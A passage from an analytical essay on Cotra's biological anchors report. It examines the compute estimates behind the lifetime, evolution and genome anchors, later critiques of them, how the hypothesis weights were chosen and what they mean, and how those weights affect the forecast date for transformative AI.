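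A calculation about video games made Cotra doubt both readings. By 2020 no model could pick up an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person. Assuming a horizon of one hour and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, the training formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million. Nobody had much reason to spend that on a program that learns games, so its absence did not count against the neural-network hypotheses. But a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and if the genome determined how much data the model needed, training the same network would have cost less than $3 million. Researchers had tried meta-learning in various ways without success, which Cotra took as substantial evidence against the genome hypothesis.

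### The lifetime hypothesis

The lifetime hypothesis starts from the computation a brain performs by age 32 and does not use the training formula. That total is 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. Cotra did not expect the methods of 2020 to learn as efficiently as a child, so she raised the median by three orders of magnitude, to 10²⁷ FLOP.

She had several reasons for moving it by more than the one OOM she had added to the speed of the brain. AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of experience and GPT-3 on about 100, and neither was close to transformative. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects, which a network would need extra compute to learn. In Christiano's comparison, learning over a lifetime is more like manufacturing a machine than running one, and human products tend to be three to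 five OOMs more expensive to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Even so, she called her choice of three OOMs somewhat arbitrary. The adjustment has a standard deviation of about five OOMs and is skewed upwards, which leaves a long tail of much larger requirements.

A large share of the lifetime distribution fell on amounts of compute that companies could already afford. Cotra reasoned that if 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP were enough, some company would probably have already trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic impact. She therefore removed all probability below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train AlphaStar, and part of the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷, removing less at higher values. She applied the same cut to every hypothesis, which removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, 10% of the short-horizon one and less than 5% of each of the others.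 The lifetime median rose from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

The lifetime hypothesis fits poorly with the training formula. For an ordinary network of the size Cotra expected, the formula gives a requirement at least two orders of magnitude above 10²⁸, even with a one-second horizon. The lifetime figure could be right only if a transformative model were far smaller than a brain and learned from feedback every few seconds, or if a large model needed far less data than the trend implied, and she thought both unlikely.

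### The evolution hypothesis

To estimate the computation behind the evolution of the human brain, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the total computation animals performed per second. She treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s, and assumed a population of 10²¹. That gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s in total, and 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

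Worms matter when estimating the compute needed to produce human intelligence because there are so many of them. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s in total, slightly less than the worms, and people did not exist for most of the period.

Cotra expected human engineers to search more efficiently than evolution. Population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, so they were probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also had a large effect on which animals survived, and researchers could design tests that depended less on it. AlphaStar used less compute than a second's worth of evolution, yet it could do far more than the jellyfish-like animals that first had neurons.

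Cotra still left the median at 10⁴¹, partly because her count might have missed something, such as the evolution of the cells that came before true neurons. Lowering the median by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below that of the long-horizon neural network, even though the evolution hypothesis is supposed to describe less efficient methods. She instead accounted for the chance of improving on evolution by giving the distribution a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail towards lower values.

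More people have tried to revise the evolution anchor than any other. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the criticisms and estimated how far each would move the figure. They point out that it is easy to confuse how much computation evolution used with how much people would need to simulate a similar process.

The second question concerns the computation needed to simulate an environment. Nuño Sempere argued that animals became intelligent by dealing with a complex environment, so a rerun of evolution would have to simulate that environment too. A blogger called meanderingmoose went further and proposed simulating every atom in the relevant organisms and their surroundings. Ege Erdil used physics to address the first question. Erdil calculated how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could support,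 using Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Erdil then subtracted about 11 orders of magnitude, mostly because real systems use much more energy than the theoretical minimum and because most sunlight contributed nothing to evolution.

| Change to the evolution anchor | New figure (FLOP) | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Add a simulated environment (Sempere) | 10⁴¹ | Negligible |
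| Convert Earth's energy at the efficiency of a human brain or body (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 6 × 10⁴⁰ or 2 × 10⁴⁰ | −0.2 or −0.7 OOM |
| Convert Earth's energy using Landauer's principle (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ | +4 OOMs |
| Allow for luck in evolution (Erdil) | 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ | 0 to +6 OOMs |
| Simulate every atom (meanderingmoose) | 10⁶⁰ | +19 OOMs |

Simulating the environment adds little to the total compute if a coarse simulation is good enough. By Ahuja and Schmidt's calculation, running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and an atmospheric simulation would add about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are more than ten OOMs smaller than the total for brains. The atomic figure is so large because it includes every atom in ten billion people, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt note that nobody has justified that factor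 of a million, and that many of the atoms had nothing to do with intelligence. They also think one FLOP per atom per second is far too low for a real molecular simulation. The dispute is therefore about how detailed the simulated world has to be, which they spent around 15 hours on without making much progress.

Ahuja and Schmidt's own figures come from Erdil's energy method, with the theoretical minimum replaced by the amount of computation a human brain or body performs per joule. They regard the results as upper bounds, because the average organism probably processes information less efficiently than a person. The results are close to Cotra's figure but are only a partial check on it, because calculating a brain's computation per joule again requires an estimate of the brain's speed.

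The allowance for luck corrects for a selection effect. Any intelligent observer's history includes the evolution of intelligence, so the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not show that it was likely. If evolution passed through several very improbable steps, a rerun with the same compute would usually fail. Erdil estimated that correcting for this would add at most six OOMs, and the correction could be zero. In the model Erdil used, improbable steps tend to be evenly spaced, which would put the last one about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the past ten million years, they would have come after the improbable steps.

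Jennifer Lin's *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022) raises the more basic objection that rerunning evolution would require specifying which designs the search may consider. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, Lin thinks evolution explored a much larger space of designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover, and that nobody knows how to describe that space. Brains, for example, have complicated feedback connections, and their structure changes during life. A search that left out the crucial feature would fail however much compute it used, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would no longer be a reliable upper bound.

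Neither Lin nor Ahuja and Schmidt quantified this objection in OOMs. In the comments on *A review of the bio anchors report*, one reader said the disagreement was about whether the brain has some "special sauce" that current algorithms lack and that imitating evolution would miss. The reader thought Lin put the probability of this at about 50% and Cotra at about 10%, and considered even 5% generous. Lin agreed with this description and replied that uncertainty about this one quantity might dominate the debate over timelines.

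### Errors that move several anchors together

If the brain performs ten times as many FLOP/s as Carlsmith estimated, the three neural-network requirements rise by 1.8 OOMs each, because speed also affects the number of parameters. The genome and lifetime requirements rise by about one OOM. The effect on the evolution requirement depends on the cause of the error. Cotra rated a nematode with about 7,500 synapses at 10⁴ FLOP/s, or roughly one operation per synapse per second, the same conversion that gives 10¹⁵ for a human brain. If that conversion is too low, the evolution requirement also rises by one OOM. If the error is specific to humans, such as a wrong count of human synapses, the evolution requirement doesn't change. Moravec's lower estimate of the brain's speed would lower the anchors by about the same amounts.

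The three neural-network hypotheses and the genome hypothesis also directly use the same adjustment from brains to models, which contributes to the spread of the evolution distribution as well. Cotra's reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100, a computer chip. These suggested that human designs were about 2.5 OOMs worse than the brain, give or take one. In a 2026 comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons have little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

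This matters because the model counts algorithmic improvements only from 2020 onwards. If the adjustment would have been the same in 2000, a forecaster working then would have reached the same requirement but counted 20 more years of improvement towards meeting it. The two forecasts would give different dates for TAI even if they used the same trends. Astral Codex Ten asked whether everyone had missed this point.

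The objection does not apply to Cotra's comparison of models with bees and mice, which depended on the state of the field and would have come out differently in 2000. Schneider-Joseph's comment, as quoted, doesn't give a better value. Under the training formula, removing the extra OOM would lower each neural-network requirement by 1.8 OOMs and the genome requirement by one. Using the full 2.5 OOMs instead would raise them by 2.7 and 1.5 OOMs, respectively.

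## What the weights mean and how they were chosen

Cotra based the components of her mixture on data, however rough, about brains, worms and neural networks, but she chose the weights using her own judgement. She told Filan that assigning them was "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and that it had attracted almost all of the criticism. Critics said that the lifetime anchor would work, or that nothing requiring less compute than the evolution anchor would. Hardly anyone argued that an anchor should be a few orders of magnitude (OOMs) higher or lower.

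People can also disagree about a weight without noticing that they mean different things by it.

### Cheapest, workable or true

Cotra defines a hypothesis's weight as the probability that the minimum compute needed to train a transformative model follows the distribution the hypothesis predicts. Rohin Shah, who summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, describes the weight more simply as the chance that a given path to a transformative model requires the least compute.

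The weight on a hypothesis that requires a lot of compute is much smaller than the chance that the hypothesis would work. Cotra thought it 90% likely that the evolution hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work, but she gave evolution a weight of only 10%, because the other 80 percentage points went to cases in which less compute would be enough.

A hypothesis's weight is not quite the probability that it is true, because several hypotheses can be true at once, unlike rival explanations of a single fact. Short-horizon training and a rerun of evolution might both produce TAI. Both hypotheses would then be true in the sense that developers could use either route, though only one could be the cheapest.

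A small example shows why this matters. Route A would cost either 10³⁰ or 10³⁶ FLOP, with equal probability, and route B would cost 10³³. A forecaster gives each route 50%. The probability of each possible requirement then depends on what the 50% refers to:

| Meaning of the 50% | 10³⁰ | 10³³ | 10³⁶ | No route works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one route is possible, and each is equally likely to be it | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
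| Both routes work, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Each route has a 50% chance of working, independently of the other | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

If both routes work, A needs less compute than the other route exactly half the time, so its correct weight on Shah's reading is 50%. But A needs less only when its requirement is 10³⁰. A forecaster who applied that weight to A's whole range of requirements would put a quarter of the probability on 10³⁶, even though the other route would always need less compute in that case. So on this reading, each component has to describe how much compute a path needs in the cases where it needs the least.

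Cotra's definition meets this condition because it refers to the minimum, but her components may not, since she mostly built them by estimating how much compute one kind of training would require. The difference is probably small for the three neural-network hypotheses. All three use the same uncertain estimates of the model's size and data needs, so a short horizon requires less compute than a long one whatever the true values are. The genome hypothesis has its own uncertainty about the number of parameters, and it would tend to require the least compute of any path when that number is low. Its component should therefore be somewhat lower than the one Cotra used.

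In a footnote, Cotra loosens the definition so that a hypothesis counts as having worked out if any training run succeeds with an amount of compute well within its range, even if the run looks nothing like the one she describes. Taken literally, this means several hypotheses could work out at once, and their probabilities could add up to more than 100%. With a requirement of 10³³ FLOP, for example, the short-horizon, medium-horizon and genome hypotheses would all have worked out. Most of her reasons for the weights concern how training would work, so it is easier to read a weight as a claim about the method than as a claim about a range. On that reading, though, people might still argue about which hypothesis was right even after somebody trains a transformative model and publishes the compute.

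In the comments on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, the readers who answered Roodman took a weight to be the chance that a hypothesis describes the first achievable TAI. This differs slightly from Shah's reading because the limits on algorithmic improvement vary between hypotheses, so the path that was cheapest with 2020 methods might not be the first that anyone can afford.

### Working down from the most expensive hypothesis

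Cotra tried some very simple weights before settling on her own. She told Filan that equal weights on all six hypotheses gave a similar median date, and so did equal weights on the three neural-network hypotheses alone. She would have been nervous if the median had moved a lot. (The chance of TAI within five or ten years did change considerably with equal weights on all six.)

In the report, Cotra starts with the evolution hypothesis, which requires the most compute. She put the probability that it or a hypothesis requiring less compute would work at 90%. Training at that level would take almost twenty orders of magnitude more compute than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020, and she thought even experts had little basis for being confident that a run so far beyond their experience would fail. She could see a case for 75%, but not for 50% or less.

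Cotra next gave an 80% probability that the long-horizon neural network hypothesis, or one requiring less compute, is correct. She called the long-horizon hypothesis a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. It makes ordinary assumptions about model size and data, and it allows for no way around feedback that takes months or years. The compute requirement could still be higher if training tends to get stuck on mediocre models instead of finding a transformative one, or if her figures for size and data are too low, but she saw no strong reason to expect either. Simple training methods had already produced language models, and language seemed to be part of many transformative tasks. The models of 2020 could not learn new skills quickly, but they might just have been too small. She could understand someone giving a probability of about a third instead of 80%, but not much lower.

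She then gave the four cheapest hypotheses their own weights, and subtraction supplied the rest:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Total for this and all cheaper hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | 35% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% |
| Remainder | 10% | 100% |

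The long-horizon weight is 15%, which is what remained of the 80% after 65% went to the hypotheses requiring less compute. The evolution weight is 10%, the difference between 80% and 90%. Cotra gives no separate argument for either weight. Cotra also considered one third defensible in place of 80%, but using it would mean cutting the first five weights by more than half on average.

Epoch AI's guide gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of the table and Shah's summary, though the neural-network family totals 65% either way. Cotra's document confirms the table's figures, because she says the three hypotheses that require the least compute total about 35%, which is only possible if the short horizon has 20%. Her estimates were still changing when she released the draft, so Epoch AI may have used another version, or the two figures may have been swapped.

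The lifetime hypothesis got only 5%, partly because machine-learning models consistently need many more examples than people do. Some people argued that learning to be a whole person might go differently from learning StarCraft, because the lessons would come in the right order and the model would at some point take over its own learning. Cotra told Filan that she didn't find this convincing, though she put some weight on the judgement of the people who did. The hypothesis also implied that the value machine learning adds to the economy would jump from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions, without passing through the levels in between.

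Filan asked whether psychology could help here. The lifetime hypothesis resembles the view that babies start as blank slates, and the evolution hypothesis resembles nativism, the view that much of the mind is inborn. Cotra had avoided that literature because she expected it to be a mess. She also doubted that the two debates line up. People might learn nearly everything they know, but do so using a learning method that evolution took a very long time to find. In that case the blank-slate view would be right about knowledge, but a childhood's worth of training would not be enough to produce TAI.

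Cotra gave the genome hypothesis a weight of 10%, despite meta-learning's poor record and her doubts about building such a compact model. She kept some weight on it because it has another interpretation, in which the genome indicates how much long-horizon training an ordinary network needs.

She gave the short horizon 20% because there might be shortcuts to quicker feedback. Several researchers had also told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation in training, and such prediction gives immediate feedback. She thought short-horizon models could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, such as answering customer-service calls or completing routine code. That would be worth a lot of money, but it would change the economy much less than the Industrial Revolution did.

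The medium horizon got the most weight, 30%. Cotra's default was a horizon of several months, which the shortcuts would have to reduce by two or three orders of magnitude to reach the medium band, compared with five or six for the short one. Tasks with feedback after hours or days also seemed to her much more valuable than tasks with feedback after seconds. Some skilled work already comes in episodes of about hours or days. A venture capitalist studies a company and then decides whether to invest, and much of law, medicine and consulting is similar.

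When asked what would change her mind, Cotra described a puzzle game in which good players need an hour to solve a level and get no score or other feedback until they succeed. She would move weight towards short horizons if a model learned the game with far less compute than an hour-long horizon implies, and towards longer ones if it needed more. She admitted that a good test of this kind was hard to devise.

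The six weights keep the same proportions throughout the forecast. In the version Cotra described to Filan, the remainder shrinks from 10% to 3% by 2100, and the six weights grow proportionally to make up the difference. She could have let the lifetime hypothesis rise from 5% in 2020 to, say, 50% by 2080 to represent a breakthrough in learning methods. She told Filan that she would have had to invent the path of the change, and that she did not see such breakthroughs as an important part of the story.

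### Compute that companies could already afford

The weights also reflect Cotra's decision to cut the probability in every component because no company had yet trained a transformative model. The share of the probability she kept rises in a straight line between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so she kept half of it at 10²⁵. She told Filan in an interview that somebody would almost certainly have trained a transformative model if it cost $1 million in 2020, but that she could infer nothing from the lack of one if it cost $30 billion.

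A cut like this should change both the shape of a component and its weight. Suppose the lifetime hypothesis starts with a weight of 10% and the cut removes 30% of its distribution. The remaining part holds 7% of the total probability. Stretching the remaining curve until its area is 1 again gives the right shape, but the weight also has to fall to 7%. Otherwise the hypothesis would keep its full weight despite having just done badly. All the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. Cotra's plotting software stretched the curve automatically, so on her charts the lifetime curve just looks taller and narrower. She allowed for the lost probability by hand when she chose the weights.

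Without this step, which removed 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon distribution, the lifetime weight would be about 7% instead of 5%, and the short-horizon weight would be about 21% instead of 20%. Cotra described the update against the lifetime hypothesis as almost a factor of two, but a loss of 30% is a factor of only 1.4. Most of the case against the lifetime hypothesis must therefore come from her other arguments.

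The evidence is also less direct than a failed experiment, because nobody had tried and failed to train a transformative model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Even AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP went into learning StarCraft. The inference depends on the assumption that companies would have noticed such a profitable opportunity and paid for it. Filan pointed out that a company might hold back if it thought the result could be catastrophic, and Cotra replied that she did not expect the companies in question to be so altruistic.

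People who expected TAI within about five years objected that markets are not that efficient. They felt she was ruling out their view in advance, and she partly agreed, though she had lowered the probability of these cases without excluding most of them. She guessed that if she had trusted markets less and thought sudden progress more likely, her forecast would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten.

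Training runs soon began to provide direct evidence in place of the argument from markets. Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's 2022 guide, and it did not transform the economy. Cotra had already removed nearly two thirds of the probability in that range.

### Shah's weights

Shah liked the report enough to adopt its model with a few changes. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah dropped the genome hypothesis and gave 30% to the short horizon, 40% to the medium and 10% to the long. That leaves 20% for the lifetime hypothesis, the evolution hypothesis and the remainder, which together had 25% in Cotra's mixture.

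Shah agreed with all of Cotra's reasons for thinking that long horizons might be avoidable and added another. If teaching a model to learn efficiently turns out to need an enormous amount of compute, researchers can instead train directly on some transformative task. Even scientific research should not then have a huge horizon. If a scientist needs a whole year to produce the equivalent of one data point, the horizon is about 2,000 hours at 40 hours a week, or 7 × 10⁶ seconds. That is near the bottom of Cotra's long band, which runs from 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds, and Shah considered it a very conservative overestimate.

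The distribution within the long band is log-uniform, so about 71% of it lies above Shah's figure of 7 × 10⁶ seconds. Anyone who accepts that figure as an upper limit should discard this part, which leaves a long band less than one order of magnitude wide.

Whether to accept it depends on what a research model has to be able to do. Cotra expected such a model to learn about unfamiliar fields quickly and with little human help, because researchers could not otherwise keep up with it. Training on many finished projects would produce that ability only if what the model learned carried over to fields the projects didn't cover. Otherwise, researchers would have to select for fast learning itself, and her argument from the length of animal generations would apply again. Shah thought that researchers would end up training something like a fast learner anyway, but suspected that this skill would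 not need such long horizons on average. Neither had experimental evidence on this.

Shah objected that the genome hypothesis relies on a training formula whose constants come from ordinary networks. Even if researchers built a model with as few parameters as the genome has bytes, Shah saw no reason to expect its data needs to follow the same formula. Shah preferred to treat genome size as fairly weak evidence about how to divide the weight between short, medium and long horizons. This is close to the interpretation Cotra herself found more plausible, except that Shah no longer counts the genome as a separate hypothesis.

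Shah used lower compute requirements, but the median date was no earlier, at about 2055, because Shah also assumed that companies would spend less and that problems such as reliability and public opposition would cause delays.

### One quantity cut into three hypotheses

The three neural-network hypotheses differ only in the range of values they assign to H, the effective horizon length. Their weights, together with the log-uniform distribution within each range, therefore form a prior distribution over H, shaped like a histogram with three bars.

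A forecaster could replace all three hypotheses with one neural-network hypothesis that has a weight of 65% and this histogram as its distribution for H, without changing the compute requirement. Writing the weights as shares of the family's total makes different people's views of H easier to compare. The last column uses equal weights, the starting values in the blank template that Cotra published for readers to enter their own weights.

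| Horizon length | Cotra | Shah | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 31% | 37.5% | 33% |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | 46% | 50% | 33% |
| 12 days to 32 years | 23% | 12.5% | 33% |
| Implied median | 5 hours | 1.6 hours | 8.8 hours |

Cotra's and Shah's median horizons differ by only half an order of magnitude, on a range that spans nine. Equal weights amount to a log-uniform distribution over the whole range, which someone might choose if they knew nothing about H beyond its limits.

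The histogram also has jumps that presumably nobody believes in. Under Cotra's weights, the probability per OOM rises by 50% as the horizon passes 17 minutes, then halves at 12 days, though nothing about training changes at those points. A smooth curve that peaks at a few hours would represent her view at least as well.

Cotra described three hypotheses about how learning works, which are distinct from the three bands, and each implies its own distribution for H. On the first, a model learns most of what it needs by predicting what comes next, and a little extra training is enough for the rest. On the second, some fixed share of the training, perhaps 1% or 10%, has to consist of very long tasks, and these account for most of the training compute. The third is the model with the fraction q, in which longer skills need fewer and fewer examples. Cotra leaned towards the second view when she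 started the project and ended up very unsure. She noticed that the people she spoke to often disagreed about timelines because they had different intuitions about which hypothesis was right.

The other hypotheses also partly overlap with the training formula. The lifetime hypothesis could come true with a very short horizon and a model at least 10,000 times smaller than Cotra expected. The evolution hypothesis could come true with a model 100 times larger than she expected and an ordinary amount of data for its size. Both cases involve extreme values of quantities already in the formula. One could argue that the whole set of weights is a coarse prior over a few parameters, which would bring Cotra's list close to the single framework Roodman wanted.

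There are still reasons to keep a list. The lifetime and evolution totals come from biology and do not depend on the formula's constants, so they would still hold if the formula were wrong. The limits on algorithmic improvement also range from one to five OOMs and are higher for harder problems. Two horizons just either side of a boundary can therefore lead to different dates, even though their compute requirements are almost the same.

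### How the list affects the probabilities

Dividing H into more or fewer bands makes no mathematical difference if the total weight stays the same, but the division can change how much total weight people assign. The template gives each of the six hypotheses one sixth and has no remainder, so the neural-network family gets 50%. Cotra gave it 65%, or 72% excluding her remainder, which is the comparable figure.

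That 50% depends on how many bands the horizon is divided into. Epoch AI counts four basic anchors, including the neural network, and equal weights on those four would give the neural network family 25%. If Cotra had divided the horizon into nine bands of one order of magnitude each, the list would have had twelve entries, and equal weights would have given the family 75% without any new evidence about AI.

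In research on how experts state probabilities, partition dependence is the tendency of people's probabilities to lean towards an equal split over whatever events the analyst lists. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* attributes this to people starting with the same probability for every listed event, an "ignorance prior", and then adjusting too little for what they know.

A question about the weather, worded in two ways, shows the effect. Some participants gave the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week. That wording suggests two possibilities, and their answers leaned towards one half. Others judged the same event, but were asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. That wording suggests seven possibilities, and their answers leaned towards one seventh.

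*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* discusses this experiment and offers a model of why it happens. People recall or imagine a number of cases, count how many favour the event, and in effect add a small equal allowance for each possibility they have in mind. Suppose 4 out of 10 imagined cases favour Sunday and the allowance is one case per possibility. With two possibilities, the answer is 5 out of 12, or 42%. With seven, it is 5 out of 17, or 29%. With 100 cases in the same proportion, the answers would be 40% and 38%, so the wording would hardly matter. The model therefore predicts that wording matters most when people know least, which matches the experiments.

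Partition dependence is more reliable in some contexts than in others. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, a replication of experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), found a clear effect in a question about weather. In a question about a sports competition, the result depended on the statistical test, and in one about business there was no sign of the effect. The paper concludes that partition dependence is real but depends on context more than expected.

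The same problem arises when an analyst divides a continuous quantity, such as horizon length, into intervals. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, which looks for ways to reduce the bias, models a stated probability as a weighted sum of a person's real support for an event and an equal share for each event on the list. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports the neural-network family at 60%, and the stated probability gives 70% weight to the evidence and 30% to equal shares. The forecaster would then give the family about 50% if it made up one of four entries on the list, 57% if it made up three of six, and 65% if it made up nine of twelve.

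It is hard to tell whether this happened to Cotra. She started from equal weights and adjusted them, as the research describes, but that doesn't show that she adjusted too little. Her final weights range from 5% to 30%, so she clearly moved some a long way. She had also thought about the question for far longer than the participants in a typical experiment. But nobody had much evidence about horizon length, and the list should matter most when evidence is scarce. A related bias would have pushed her in the same direction. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes experts who spread probability too evenly over categories, so that the likeliest ones get too little. If Cotra did this, her real confidence in the medium horizon was higher than 30%.

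Some analysts correct for such biases by comparing an expert's past estimates with the true values, but no such record exists for the compute requirements of transformative AI. A forecaster can still ask the same question in several forms and check whether the answers agree, for instance by drawing a curve for H directly and then adding up the probability in each band. Cotra partly does this by starting with the hypotheses that require the most compute and working down. Her 90% and 80% are answers to yes-or-no questions, so they do not depend on how many hypotheses lie on either side of the dividing line. But the default for a yes-or-no question is one half, and her answers may be biased toward it. If so, her true confidence that the evolution hypothesis or something requiring less compute would work was above 90%, and the remainder should be below 10%.

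## What the weights do to the forecast

A rough calculation from Cotra's figures suggests that the weights, which drew most of the criticism, account for about half of the mixture's width. It also suggests that they have a large effect on the chance of TAI in the next decade or so but a surprisingly small effect on the median.

### How much of the spread lies between the hypotheses

Cotra did not publish how much of her mixture's variance lies within the hypotheses and how much lies between them. The numbers below are approximate and come from applying the law of total variance to her medians, her weights and a few of her remarks. They exclude the 10% remainder, which has no variance because it has no location, and use the other weights rescaled to sum to 1. Cotra drew the remainder on her charts as a dummy curve, whose position does not affect the forecast.

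The variance between hypotheses depends only on the medians and the weights. The weighted mean of the six exponents is 34.6. The lifetime hypothesis lies 6.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) below that and has a rescaled weight of 5.6%, so it contributes 0.056 × 6.6², or about 2.4, to the variance.

Estimating the variance within hypotheses takes more guesswork. Cotra gives a standard deviation of about five OOMs for the adjustments to the lifetime and evolution totals, but none for the neural-network curves. Her cut for compute that companies could already afford removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4.5. A bell curve centred on 31 with that standard deviation would lose 10% of its area to the cut, while one with a standard deviation of 3 would lose only 3%. The same reasoning gives the lifetime curve a standard deviation of about 3.5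 before the cut, less than her stated five, perhaps because she skewed the curve. The table shows the values after the cut.

| Hypothesis | Rescaled weight | Median exponent | Share of variance between hypotheses | Standard deviation within | Share of variance within hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5.6% | 28 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Short horizon | 22.2% | 31 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Genome | 11.1% | 33.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
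| Medium horizon | 33.3% | 34.5 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Long horizon | 16.7% | 38 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Evolution | 11.1% | 41 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Total | 100% | | 11.9 | | 17.0 |

The variance between hypotheses is 11.9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.5 OOMs. Adding the variance within hypotheses, 17.0, gives a total of 28.9, so the mixture's standard deviation is about 5.4 OOMs. Disagreement between the hypotheses accounts for 41% of the total variance, compared with 91% in the toy example with two distant hypotheses.

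The 41% depends on how wide the neural-network curves are. Cotra allowed about three OOMs of error on either side of her estimate of the model's speed. If that range covers two standard deviations, the neural-network curves have a standard deviation of only 2.8, and the share rises to 56%. So the claim that the weights shape the output more than the parameters within each hypothesis is at best barely true. With the wider curves, learning which hypothesis is right would reduce the standard deviation from 5.4 to about 4.1. Learning exactly how fast a transformative model has to run would reduce it by about as much, if speed explains nearly all of the width of the neural-network curves.

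The lifetime and evolution hypotheses have a sixth of the weight but account for 59% of the variance between hypotheses, because the calculation squares their distance from the mean. This figure is affected by rounding. If the exponents for short and long horizons are 31.5 and 37, the mean is 34.5, the spread between hypotheses falls to 3.2, and the two extreme hypotheses account for 69% of the variance. The medians and weights in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, which differ slightly from Cotra's, give a mean of 34.8 and a spread of 3.1.

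Equal weights double the combined weight of the lifetime and evolution hypotheses from a sixth to a third. The mean falls only slightly, from 34.6 to 34.3, while the spread between hypotheses grows from 3.5 to 4.3 (3.2 to 4.1 with the rounded exponents). The spread of the whole mixture grows much less, from 5.4 to 5.8, because it also includes the uncertainty within the hypotheses.

Variance is a poor guide to dates, though. If the evolution anchor moved from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP, the top of the range that Erdil's allowance for luck produces, the variance between hypotheses would roughly double, from 11.9 to 24.1. The median of the mixture would rise by only about 0.1 OOM, because nearly all of the evolution curve already lies above the median, and how far above doesn't matter. Much of the argument about the evolution anchor is therefore about a number that has little effect on the date when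 TAI becomes more likely than not.

### Moving weight in one direction or in both

The median moves when probability crosses it. If a forecaster moves a small weight δ from hypothesis A to hypothesis B,

change in median ≈ −δ × [F_B(m) − F_A(m)] / p(m)

Here m is the current median, F_A(m) and F_B(m) are the shares of the two curves below m, and p(m) is the mixture's probability per OOM at m. In the approximation above, p(m) is about 7.6%.

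About 98% of the lifetime curve lies below the median, compared with 49% of the medium-horizon curve and 10% of the evolution curve. Moving 20 percentage points from the medium-horizon hypothesis to the lifetime hypothesis lowers the median by roughly 0.2 × 0.49 / 0.076, or 1.3 OOMs. If half of the 20 points go to the evolution hypothesis instead, the changes nearly cancel, and the median falls by roughly 0.1 OOMs.

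The next table applies several sets of weights to the full curves, which are bell curves with the standard deviations inferred above and Cotra's cut. The calculation again assumes that one of the six hypotheses is right. Shah did not give separate weights for the lifetime hypothesis, the evolution hypothesis and the remainder, so Shah's row divides their combined 20% in Cotra's proportions.

| Weights | Median exponent | Chance that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough | Chance that 10⁴⁰ FLOP is not enough |
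|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 34.5 | 9% | 16% |
| Equal on all six | 34.1 | 12% | 18% |
| Shah | 34.0 | 10% | 14% |
| 20 points from medium horizon, split between lifetime and evolution | 34.3 | 12% | 20% |
| 20 points from medium horizon to lifetime | 32.9 | 17% | 14% |
| 20 points from medium horizon to evolution | 35.7 | 8% | 26% |
| Medium horizon only | 34.6 | 6% | 11% |

Splitting the 20 points between the two extremes changes the median by only about 0.2 OOM, but it raises the chance of a very low requirement by a third and the chance of a very high one by a quarter. Giving all 20 to the lifetime hypothesis nearly doubles the chance that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough and lowers the median by about 1.5 OOMs. This drop is slightly larger than the formula predicts because the mixture has less probability per OOM below its median.

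The median is much steadier in Cotra's mixture than in the toy example, where moving ten points of weight shifted it by 4.6 orders of magnitude, because the medium-horizon and genome curves cover the middle of the range and overlap with the neighbouring curves.

The column for 10²⁸ FLOP roughly describes the forecast for 2030. With the remainder included, Cotra's 9% becomes 8%, which is the probability of TAI by 2030 that Epoch AI reports for her best-guess settings. The short-horizon hypothesis contributes about 44% of this probability, the medium horizon 21%, and the lifetime hypothesis 29%, which is five times its share of the weight. Doubling the lifetime hypothesis's weight, and taking the extra from the medium horizon, would add about two percentage points to the chance of TAI by 2030 and lower the median by about a third of an OOM.

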